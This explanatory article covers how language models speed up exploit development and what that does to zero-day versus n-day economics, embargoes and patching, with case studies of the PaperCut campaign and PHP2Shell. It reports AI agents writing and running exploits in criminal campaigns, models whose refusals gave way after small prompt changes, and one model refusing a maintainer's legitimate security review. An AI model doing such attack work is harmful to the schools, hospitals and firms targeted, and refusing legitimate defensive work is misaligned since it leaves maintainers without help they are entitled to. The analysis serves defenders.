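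Both sets of results can be true. Ullah's team built a system around the steps where Liu's agents went wrong, and their sample contained many libraries as well as services. Liu's team mostly used agents that others had built for writing software or for general security testing. The difference suggests that in 2025 a capable attacker could get much better results from the same models by organising the work well. Liu's team also cites another 2025 project in which AI systems produced exploits for published CVEs in 10 to 15 minutes.

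### Have newer models overtaken those results?

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the network company Cisco, tested 17 models in a June 2026 study, but their results are weak evidence of whether the exploits work. Each model received information about a flaw, ranging from the bare CVE description to advisories and related material on the code-sharing site GitHub, and wrote an exploit in a single attempt, with no error messages to learn from. Another language model then graded the answer on eight criteria, including correctness and reproducibility. The grading did not involve running the code, and a model judge may well give high marks to an exploit that fails because of one wrong detail.

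The study's result for small models is more worrying. Chen's team took a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained it further on a cleaned collection of published exploits, which raised its score by more than 42.5%. With a simple method for discarding poor answers, the model rivalled some of the commercial ones. A model of that size can run on a good home computer, where no AI company can refuse a request or close an account.

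Refusals were already a weak obstacle. In Chen's early tests, o3 refused about 40% of requests for exploits and GPT-5 more than 82%, even when the prompts used well-known tricks for getting round a model's restrictions. The later GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused fewer than 10% after small changes to the prompts. These figures come from single questions and may differ for agents.

The best comparison for the strongest models comes from Firefox. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser during Anthropic's work with its maker, Mozilla. Anthropic then had the model try to write exploits. According to Chen and colleagues, hundreds of runs cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits. This looked reassuring, because a browser is far harder to attack than most of the programs in the 2025 experiments.

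In April 2026, Anthropic's Carlini and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. That model, Claude Mythos Preview, produced 181 working exploits. They also gave it a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write programs that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. This is a hard form of the n-day problem, because kernel exploits have traditionally been written by specialists.

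The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body without a seller's incentive to describe the model as powerful, reached similar conclusions. It tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours by the institute's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

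The costs in these experiments differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because a "working exploit" can mean very different things.

| Experiment | What counted as success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Exploiting one of 15 known flaws, many in simple web software | $8.80 per success |
| Ullah and colleagues, CVE-GENIE | Triggering a known flaw and passing a separate test | $2.77 per CVE, perhaps $5.44 per success |
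| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Taking control of a test version of Firefox | About $2,000 per success |
| Carlini and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview | Gaining full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary account | Under $2,000 for each of two published examples |

Crashing sqlparse counts as a success in the second row, but it would be of little use to a thief. A flaw like Ferry's, where a badly chosen file name is enough to run commands, probably takes relatively little work to exploit. Flaws in browsers and operating systems take much more, because their makers have spent decades adding protections and an exploit must get past each one.

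The negative Firefox result is out of date, and o3 failed partly because it wasn't given a suitable system to work in. Repeating Liu's test on the same 80 flaws with a 2026 model would show directly whether newer models still fail on ordinary web services, but nobody appears to have done this. A model that can get through a simulated company network has to handle logins and several connected machines, so it would be surprising if it still failed on ordinary web services. Models stronger than Mythos Preview have also come out since April.

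### A private copy and somebody else's server

An exploit that works on the attacker's own copy of Ferry may fail at the hospital if its version or settings differ. The hospital may also let only staff upload files. Liu's result on login information matters here because a real attacker often has no account and no researcher to supply one. The hospital's server will probably not show error messages to strangers either, so the attacker loses the feedback that made the earlier attempts productive.

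There may also be people and software watching for attacks. Fifty failed uploads on a private copy go unnoticed, but on the hospital's server they might set off an alarm, and an administrator could block the attacker. The experiments mostly leave out this monitoring. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would raise an alert, so the institute said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the Firefox tests, Anthropic had also removed the sandbox, a barrier that keeps an attack on one part of the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. On an ordinary user's machine, those exploits would have needed at least one more flaw.

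These are good reasons not to treat a laboratory success rate as the share of real servers an agent could break into. But the same obstacles protect a particular target more than they protect users in general. An attacker can do nearly all the development unobserved on a private copy and send only the finished exploit over the internet. If it fails at the hospital, it may still work at the accountancy office, which doesn't check its logs and won't install the patch for another year and a half.

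### The framework that Google found

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gave the first public account of attackers automating the whole process. The group had found a program called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) reports that whenever the maker of a popular web application announced a patch, the program compared the code before and after, looked for the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. It used several language models, including leading commercial ones and some running on the operator's own equipment. According to Free Press Journal's *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*, the program chained several agents together.

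This is close to what Ullah's team had built for research, but it was used against real websites. It was also new to Google. In May, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* had announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google thought it might have stopped that attack before it began. In September, Google's threat group still had not seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets.

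Nobody has publicly identified the operator. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, attributes the attacks to Russian speakers. The evidence Riley mentions is a Russian comment in the program's settings file, asking whoever is setting up the program to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds very much like a chatbot talking to its user, so an AI system may also have written part of the framework. The operator would presumably still have been speaking Russian to it. None of this points to a government or shows whether one person or a group was involved.

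The operator used the server for real attacks. It held data taken from victims, and judging by the records, the main targets appear to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education. It is less clear how much AI-written exploits contributed. The server also held scripts for brute-forcing, which means trying large numbers of passwords, and for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder keep control of a website. Some of the stolen data could therefore have come from guessed passwords. Other scripts removed webshells left by rival attackers, so at least some of the targets had probably been broken into before. Successful attacks on such sites are weak evidence that the same methods would work against well-defended systems.

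Other attackers are using AI for parts of the job. From late August to early October, one of them scanned organisations across Asia with a modified version of PentAGI, a free agent for security testing. Liu's team considered PentAGI among 20 agents in 2025 but did not include it in their final three. Attackers do not need the best agent if a weaker one finds enough vulnerable systems. In late August, some security researchers also used language models to write working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, within a day of disclosure.

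Google's researchers add that systems like exploit_agent are easier to detect for now, because an agent with no limits on its actions leaves many traces. Google has a commercial interest here too, since it sells protection, but the exposed server is much firmer evidence than the time-to-exploit statistics. It let investigators see the AI system itself, which was possible only because the operator was careless.

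## Do attackers still need zero-days?

Attackers often don't need zero-days if they want to break into many organisations and don't much mind which ones. The program that Google found in November worked from published patches. Riley reports that Google's researchers think this may be a more efficient use of language models than hunting for zero-days, because a patched flaw comes with a finite amount of material to study. Someone looking for an unknown flaw may pay for a search of a million lines of code and find nothing. But models are getting better at that search too, and a zero-day has an advantage over any n-day because nobody has been able to install a patch for it.

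### What an exploit has to earn

A simple formula describes the choice:

profit = reachable systems × share still open × value per system − cost of the exploit

Suppose outsiders can reach 1,000 servers that run the same program, and each is worth $500 to a criminal who breaks in. (These numbers are invented.) A zero-day works on every server, so if it costs $300,000 to find or buy, the profit is $200,000. An exploit for an n-day costs only $20,000, but by the time it is ready, owners have patched 60% of the servers. The other 400 bring in $200,000, for a profit of $180,000, so the zero-day is slightly more profitable.

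Now suppose AI cuts the cost of the n-day exploit to $500 and produces it so soon after the patch is released that 90% of the servers are still vulnerable. The n-day then becomes far more profitable than the zero-day. If AI also cuts the cost of the zero-day to $30,000, the zero-day becomes more profitable again.

| Exploit | Cost | Share still open | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day, without AI | $300,000 | 100% | $200,000 |
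| N-day, without AI | $20,000 | 40% | $180,000 |
| N-day, with AI | $500 | 90% | $449,500 |
| Zero-day, with AI | $30,000 | 100% | $470,000 |

The result depends on which cost falls more. If an AI-written n-day exploit costs $500, a zero-day pays better only if it costs less than $50,500, about a sixth of its original price. The $500 is an assumed figure, but it is within the range from the experiments with known flaws, which cost from a few dollars to about $2,000 per exploit.

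Speed matters more than price here. AI raises the profit from the n-day by $269,500, of which $250,000 comes from reaching servers before their owners patch them and only $19,500 from the cheaper exploit. For a program with few users, the cheaper exploit matters more. With 50 reachable servers instead of 1,000, the old n-day exploit loses $10,000, the AI-written one earns $22,000, and even the cheaper zero-day loses $5,000. A product like Ferry may have been safe for years largely because attacking it paid too little, but at $500 per exploit, an attacker can profit from just two open servers.

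The formula fits a criminal who will take any victim. A spy who wants one ministry's files has only one reachable system, perhaps worth millions. If the ministry installs patches within a day, the spy still needs a zero-day, because an n-day exploit that is ready on the second day gains nothing, however little it cost.

Attackers were choosing between zero-days and known flaws before AI could help them. Google (2023) counted 41 zero-days that attackers had used in 2022, down from 69 in 2021, and warned against reading the drop as a clear success. On Android phones, patches sometimes took so long to reach users that attackers could use publicly known flaws as if they were zero-days. In those cases, nearly all phones stayed vulnerable for months, so attackers had little reason to pay for a zero-day.

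### Google's count for 2025 and 2026

If AI has made n-days more attractive, attackers should be using more of them, and their use of zero-days should be growing more slowly or falling. The best recent figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the main counts. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. Exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026.

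These periods have different lengths, so monthly rates are easier to compare. The table also includes two rows that follow by subtraction.

| Exploited flaws | 2025, per month | January to August 2026, per month |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| The rest, presumably n-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| High-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| Not high-risk | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Google's researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from n-days. That is probably right, but the majority is small, with n-days accounting for about 4 of the 7 extra flaws a month and zero-days for the other 3. It also depends on rounding. Google Cloud's separate review counted 90 zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month, and with that figure the growth splits almost evenly. N-days did grow much faster in proportion. Their rate more than doubled, while the rate for zero-days rose by a little over a third. The 2026 n-day count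 will probably also rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit flaws disclosed in July and August.

Attackers as a group used more zero-days even as the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days fell from roughly three-quarters to about 62% in 2026. The formula would lead us to expect this if both kinds of exploit were getting easier to develop.

The rows on risk show that the whole increase is in high-risk flaws, while the rate for lower-risk ones did not change. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst quoted in The Record (Greig, 2026), says a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security and no major obstacle in the attacker's way, and that attackers can normally exploit it reliably and on a wide scale. In the formula, these flaws have many reachable systems and a high value for each. Attackers appear to be concentrating on the most profitable flaws, whether or not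 a patch exists.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that the cost of exploits was the main thing holding attackers back. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed this year, or about one in 431. If a $500 exploit pays for itself after two servers, far more of the other 430 flaws should be worth trying. Google certainly misses some attacks, but even VulnCheck's longer list puts the share at only 1.4%. Many flaws must be in programs that outsiders can't reach or can reach only with a password. Even with a cheap exploit, somebody still has to turn access into money after a break-in.

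Google is cautious about what caused the growth in n-days. Its researchers write that "it is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible or efficient" to have AI tools analyse patches, announcements and proof-of-concept code than to discover new zero-days. This is a reasonable guess. The study's summary makes the stronger claim that AI is "measurably changing" the pace of exploitation. Google measured the pace, but none of its published counts separates attacks that involved AI from attacks that didn't.

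Published exploit code could explain some of the growth even if attackers don't use AI, because it also reduces the work needed to exploit an n-day. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found attackers exploiting 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code within 48 hours, the fastest after 35 minutes. The 91% presumably refers to the flaws that CrowdStrike saw attackers use. It can't refer to all flaws with public code, because public exploits for 2025 flaws run to many thousands and Google counted 127 exploited flaws that year. Even so, an attacker who can download an exploit within the hour has little need for a model to write one, though a model might help repair it.

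Counting flaws can also hide how many attacks each one causes. A zero-day used against one embassy and an n-day used against 5,000 small firms each add one to Google's total. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* classifies break-ins by how the attacker got in, using a subset of the attacks on Google's cloud customers. Flaws in third-party software accounted for 2.9% of them in the first half of 2025 and 44.5% in the second. Attackers mostly used publicly known flaws. A jump that large in six months probably came largely from one or two big campaigns, so it isn't a trend yet. Weak or missing passwords, which let attackers in without a zero-day or an n-day, still accounted for 27.2% of break-ins in the second half, down from 47.1% in the first.

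### One operator and 440 print servers

In late summer 2026, one criminal used AI to carry out hundreds of break-ins within about two days of a vendor's announcement. The target was PaperCut, a program that schools and companies install on their own servers to manage printing. The main account comes from GreyNoise, a company that runs sensors around the internet to record attacks. A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, investigated an attack on a PaperCut server, traced it to the same operator and found a folder of working files that anyone could open. It describes those files in *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*.

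The attack needed two flaws, one that let an outsider change PaperCut's settings without logging in and another that let a certain setting make the program run the outsider's code. On Windows, PaperCut runs by default with the highest privileges on the machine, and the machine usually belongs to the organisation's central network of accounts, so it is a good place for an intruder to start.

The two PaperCut flaws were zero-days when unknown attackers first used them. Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026) records that attacks were already under way when the vendor published its advisory on 27 August, before the flaws had CVE numbers. The vendor released an emergency patch that day, according to SC Media. Help Net Security's *PaperCut NG/MF vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks* (2026) reports that the vendor identified both flaws and released a second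 patch a day later. The AI campaign began on 31 August, so for its operator the flaws were n-days. Google would presumably still count both as zero-days, so its zero-day share would include flaws that did much of their known damage after a patch was out.

GreyNoise gives the times to the second.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The operator's system creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the versions from before and after the patch |
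| 15:54 | It compares the versions and develops exploits |
| 16:04 | It asks the operator for permission to continue |
| 18:39 | First commands run on a victim's server, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts, with 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The operator broke into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers belonged to schools and universities, probably because they are PaperCut's usual customers.

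The operator went from an empty workspace to the first victim in less than four hours. The experts Ablon and Bogart studied took a median of 22 days to build an exploit, but they didn't have a patch to compare. The operator also had practice. GreyNoise had been watching one of the same machines attack other companies' products since early July.

#### What the human did

GreyNoise emphasizes the "hundreds of AI agents", while Blackpoint Cyber stresses that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". The recovered files support Blackpoint's reading. Many are progress notes by an AI assistant working for somebody. One refers to material "requested by user", and another records that the user had interrupted a long scan. A person also gave permission to continue, had a list from earlier campaigns of countries to avoid, and seems to have decided which victims to pursue further.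 In several cases, days passed between the break-in and the next step because the operator had done nothing.

The AI mostly did engineering work. It appears to have compared the two versions, reproduced the attack in a private lab, and written and kept improving a tool to use it on many servers. After each session it noted what had worked, what was blocking progress and what to try next, so that a later session could continue the work. When the attack failed on 291 servers, it sorted the failures by cause in its notes, which made it possible to fix each group separately. On 161 servers the attack seemed to go through but the expected output never appeared. On 60 the code ran but could not create an administrator account, sometimes for basic reasons such as the server not running Windows.

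Ordinary programs did the repetitive work. One could handle 200 servers at once and retry failures up to 100 times. Eleven break-ins in 26 seconds look more like the work of such a program than of a model analyzing each victim, so some of the hundreds of agents GreyNoise reported may have done little more than start scripts. When the AI-written exploit proved unreliable, the operator switched to a ready-made PaperCut attack from a public toolkit.

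GreyNoise identifies the model as one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, running inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Codex was only the harness, the program that passes a model's requests to tools and returns the results. As far as GreyNoise could tell, no OpenAI model was involved. Blackpoint could not determine which model made each change, so other models may also have been used. But if GreyNoise's identification is right, an attacker did not need a leading American model, or approval from a company that restricts access to one, to do all this.

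#### What the operator got for it

The operator collected passwords or other login details from 280 of the 440 servers, but GreyNoise saw the operator gain full control of a network at only 12 organisations. In the fastest case, the operator went from an ordinary foothold to full control in five minutes. The number is low partly because the operator had not yet got to many of the victims when GreyNoise last looked. Better defences may also have kept it down. In at least one case, a filter that Cloudflare puts in front of its customers' websites stopped the attack completely.

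The campaign also hit 20 servers in eight countries, including South Africa, Brazil and China, that were on the operator's list of 28 to avoid. GreyNoise treats this as agents departing from their instructions, which may be right. Muddled target lists could also explain it, since Blackpoint found that the list changed during the campaign and that a later note repeated the instruction to leave out Brazil and South Africa. Either mistake could increase the risk of arrest for a criminal who avoids some countries for fear of their police.

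Blackpoint concludes that the biggest effect of AI was to reduce human effort, and the formula above has no place for that. It can be added as a cost for the work on each victim:

profit = reachable systems × share still open × (value per system − work per system) − cost of the exploit

In the earlier example, 900 open servers were worth $500 each and the exploit cost $500. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person has to do $450 worth of work on each server. The profit is then $44,500. If AI cuts that work to $50, the profit rises to $404,500. This saving of $360,000 is larger than everything AI saved on the exploit. The saving would be just as useful with a zero-day, so it makes mass attacks of both kinds more attractive without favoring n-days over zero-days.

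Other operators have had less success with similar tools. Unit 42 describes one who used a DeepSeek model as an attacker and gave it orders through Telegram. The model looked for vulnerable systems, collected existing exploit tools and started attacks without further help. The initial exploitation failed because of how the target was set up. Recorded Future (2026) found that most of the AI use it could observe in the first half of 2026 added to attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them with fully autonomous operations. PaperCut also fits that description, though its results were much more serious.

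### The zero-day that Google caught in May

AI has also helped criminals with at least one zero-day. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several prominent criminals had been planning a mass attack together. One of their exploits was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, such as a code from a phone. The script targeted a popular free tool that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. Google told the tool's maker, which SiliconANGLE (2026) says has since issued a patch.

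Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to discover the flaw and to write the exploit. The evidence it published came from the script, which contained many textbook-style explanatory notes and detailed help menus that a criminal writing for his own use would be unlikely to include. The script also gave the flaw a severity score that no one had assigned to it. Language models invent scores like this when they imitate security reports. Google did not believe the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, and it did not name another.

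This is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the code. Google's argument that AI helped find it rests on the type of flaw. The tool's programmer had written an exception to the two-factor check, assuming that certain requests could be trusted. Abusing such an exception doesn't crash anything, so the usual automatic tools, which look for crashes and dangerous handling of input, tend to miss it. A language model can read the code, work out what the programmer was trying to enforce and notice that the exception contradicts it, but so can a careful human reader. The public evidence makes it likely but not certain that AI played a part in the discovery, though Google may have further evidence that it hasn't published.

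The flaw was less valuable because the attacker already needed a working username and password, which reduces the number of reachable systems in the formula. If the criminals had passwords for 5% of 1,000 servers worth $500 each, they could earn at most $25,000. No one would pay $300,000, or even $30,000, for such a flaw, but it would be worth having if a model could find it for $2,000. Cheap discovery may therefore produce many modest zero-days that nobody used to look for, along with the powerful ones that governments buy.

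SiliconANGLE reports that mistakes in the criminals' implementation would probably have hindered them even without Google's intervention, so they might not have earned anything. An AI system that invents a severity score may also get more important details wrong.

### A flaw that AI found for the other side

In the remaining case, defenders found the flaw. In early 2026 an AI research agent called Hacktron AI discovered CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust software that technical staff use to control other people's computers remotely. The flaw, the same kind of mistake as the one in Ferry, let outsiders run commands on the server without logging in. According to Markovic, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of public disclosure, and five more did so within seven days. They stole data and installed malicious programs, including some that use the victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency.

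The case shows how quickly attackers exploit a valuable n-day, but it isn't evidence that they used AI. Google attributes the discovery to an AI agent and does not report how the attackers made their exploits. Skilled people were also well able to write an exploit in four days before 2026.

Six groups in a week point to a weakness of n-days that the formula leaves out, which is that everyone gets the patch at the same time. If six criminals with equally cheap tools divide the 900 open servers of the earlier example between them, each earns $74,500 instead of $449,500. Even the old zero-day for $300,000 then pays better, provided that only one attacker has it. The division is rarely so neat, because some victims can be robbed twice. But as AI lets more people exploit a patch on the first day, being the only one who knows about a flaw should become a bigger advantage.

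AI agents like Hacktron's also add to the supply of n-days, since every flaw they report leads to a patch that attackers can study. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google thinks this mostly reflects where researchers point their agents. The title of Markovic's article claims more than the data supports. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69% of the others, and 58% as medium-risk, compared with 28%. About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so AI-found flaws don't seem to be high-risk any more often than others, and all of the growth in exploitation was among high-risk flaws.

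### Which cost is falling faster?

Finding unknown flaws has clearly become easier for those with the best models. According to Recorded Future, Mozilla credited Claude Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed. That was about twelve times as many as Claude Opus 4.6 had found a few months earlier. A criminal with the same model could presumably have found many of them, but Mozilla found them first, and its fixes made them useless as zero-days.

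Vendors can make zero-days harder to find by running a strong model over their own code before attackers do and fixing the easy flaws. For this reason, deSouza expects code to eventually become harder to exploit than ever, after a risky transition. Nothing similar makes n-day exploits harder to develop. Each fix gives attackers another patch to compare with the old code, and every new model makes the comparison easier. In software from makers as careful as Mozilla, n-days should therefore become more attractive relative to zero-days over time. Ferry's maker, which overlooked a simple flaw for six years, may not search its code at all, in which case both kinds of exploit will become easier to develop.

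Well-funded attackers seem to be pursuing both known flaws and zero-days. Google reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to have a model analyse known CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google thinks the group could hardly have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. Another group, UNC2814, told Gemini to act as a security expert and help find new flaws in router software. Neither observation includes a success rate, so it is unclear what the groups achieved.

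For most organisations, the difference between a zero-day and an n-day now depends largely on how fast they patch. Against a hospital that takes 35 days to install a patch, an n-day exploit ready on the first day is nearly as useful as a zero-day. A US federal agency that meets the three-day deadline leaves attackers far less time, so they have much more reason to pay for a zero-day.

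## Does announcing a flaw now help attackers before it helps users?

An organisation can install a fix only after the vendor releases it, and the release shows attackers where to look. The software industry usually handles this with coordinated disclosure, the sequence of private report, embargo, patch and announcement that Ferry's maker followed. The embargo customarily lasts at most 90 days (Ferry's maker needed 40), after which the researcher may publish with or without a patch. Without a limit, a vendor might never fix the flaw.

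An embargo protects users only if no attacker learns of the flaw while it lasts. AI makes that less likely because an agent may find the same flaw independently, especially if somebody accidentally reveals roughly where it is.

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, can also reveal a flaw before users can install the fix. Many projects, including the programming language OCaml, ask people to report serious flaws privately. But open-source programmers often review each other's changes in public, so a fix may be visible for days before it is released. During that time, anyone watching can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and start building an attack.

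### Ten minutes in August

In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain OCaml's compiler, describes what happened when he repaired such a flaw. In August he received a private report of a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software. This kind of flaw can let an outsider reach files outside the folder a server is meant to share. Whoever found it had used Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models.

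Before studying the patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked his own agent to look for problems in how the affected code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused for security reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also wrote an exploit for a local server in under a minute. He then put the fix on a public site so that other programmers could check it. Within about ten minutes, his own website was receiving requests that matched the flaw. Normally the review would take a few days, and the release would follow within a week or two.

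His experiment shows that an agent can find a flaw from a rough idea. He concludes that a rumour is now enough for attackers, but he gave the agent more than a rumour. He knew which library was at fault and what kind of mistake to look for, and he could point the agent at the right code.

The evidence that attackers did the same is weaker. Automated programs constantly try old path traversal tricks on websites. A site that gets 100 such requests a day has about a 50% chance of receiving at least one in any given ten minutes. At 10 a day, the chance is 7%. Madhavapeddy says the requests matched the exact pattern of the bug, which makes coincidence less likely, but he gives no count for the days before. He doesn't report that any request succeeded, and he gives no evidence that a model sent them. Madhavapeddy (2026) mentioned in a separate post that he had recently dealt with several open-source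 flaws, but one detailed case can't show how often this happens.

He also cites attacks on two programs soon after advisories described their flaws. The first attempt on marimo, a programming notebook, came 9 hours after the advisory, although no exploit code was public. The first attempt on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, came after 20 hours. In both cases the attackers had a published description to work from, and a skilled person could have developed the attack in that time.

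Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, called the post "somewhat alarming" and thinks such speed is incompatible with existing embargo practices. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) agreed in a single sentence and quoted Willison. Neither adds another case of an attack that followed a rumour. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, as confirmation, but Craig-Wood's comment is about the number of reports. The project received about 20 in its first ten years and over 40 in a single month this summer, and about three-quarters of the recent reports contained something that needed attention.

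The delay in assigning CVE numbers that Craig-Wood describes may matter more. GitHub used to assign them to his project's flaws within two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes before the numbers exist. Attackers can read those fixes immediately, while an organisation that tracks flaws by CVE number may not know it needs them.

### How PHP2Shell got out

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. The flaws can let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. In October 2026, they were a much larger test of the embargo system than cohttp had been.

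The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of the flaws to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs while repairing something else. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair risked breaking other software, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure". On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme, reported a way to run commands through the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. PHP's team then made the repair its top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

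On 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built open-source software, that something was coming in PHP. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) reports the claim by Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, that the company found the same issue that night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. This case shows the power of a rumour better than cohttp does, because the hint seems to have named little more than the language. But the account comes from the company itself, and Lorenc was using it to defend a controversial decision.

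Somebody tried to exploit PHP2Shell on Amazon's decoy systems the next day, four days before the flaw was disclosed. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, reports that Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the information, which could have come from a leak or an independent discovery.

The embargo collapsed on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) reports that an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News was removed, but screenshots had already spread. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real and published both CVE numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, the forum user later claimed not to have known about any restrictions. PHP brought the release forward by a day.

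| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoys record an attempt |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start to circulate online |
| 20 October, 21:57 | Decoys run by the security company OffSeq receive a request that resembles an attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon's decoys record the first of several exploits, apparently from different attackers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes fixed versions |
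| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches |
| 21 October, by about 14:45 | Cloudflare has seen tens of thousands of attempts since the release |
| 21 October, by about 16:00 | Cloudflare has seen hundreds of thousands |

Cloudflare had seen only thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the release, but its count later reached the millions. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release, including sites of French public administrations and the University of Vienna.

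These figures suggest that secrecy had worked until about the last week. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that one telltale feature of the attacks had not appeared on its decoys in the six weeks before 20 October. OffSeq has few decoys, so it could easily have missed a careful attacker, but not many people can have been trying the method.

### Millions of attempts, few known break-ins

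By 22 October Amazon was describing the flaws as broadly exploited, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen a successful attack, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that Defiant, which protects more than 5 million WordPress sites, had blocked over 74,000 attempts and probes but had found no confirmed break-ins.

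The attempts were still increasing on 26 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* cites a laboratory in Delft whose sensors had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Of those addresses, 171 were sending code rather than just probing. But watchTowr's head of threat intelligence answered "a firm 'No'" when asked whether anyone was exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately.

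Working exploits existed by then. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 attacks that took control of his decoy servers, which by his own account he had set up to make the attack easy. The security company Trail of Bits had a private exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked on ordinary production settings. Neither result shows how many real servers attackers had entered. CISA confirmed exploitation on 26 October, but its extent remained unclear, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). CISA can add a flaw to its catalog on the strength of failed attempts or attacks on decoys, so the listing that week doesn't show that attackers had entered real servers. By the same rule, PHP2Shell has a time-to-exploit of minus four days, although nobody has shown that an attacker broke into a real server before the patch.

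One early report of a real victim did not hold up. On 23 October Unit 42 said attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency and reached password data within two hours. It withdrew the link two days later, because it could not confirm that the attackers had got in through these flaws. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) carries both the original claim and the retraction. (The Hacker News is a news site, unrelated to the forum.)

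Stronger evidence came at the end of the month from Dream, an Israeli security company that had recovered an attacker's files. According to Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, the attacker narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 suitable ones and broke into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of these, the attacker only installed a way to get back in. The other two appeared to belong to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker went much further. GreyNoise separately counted at least six successful exploitations, but some or all of these may have been on decoys, because it works mainly from its own sensors.

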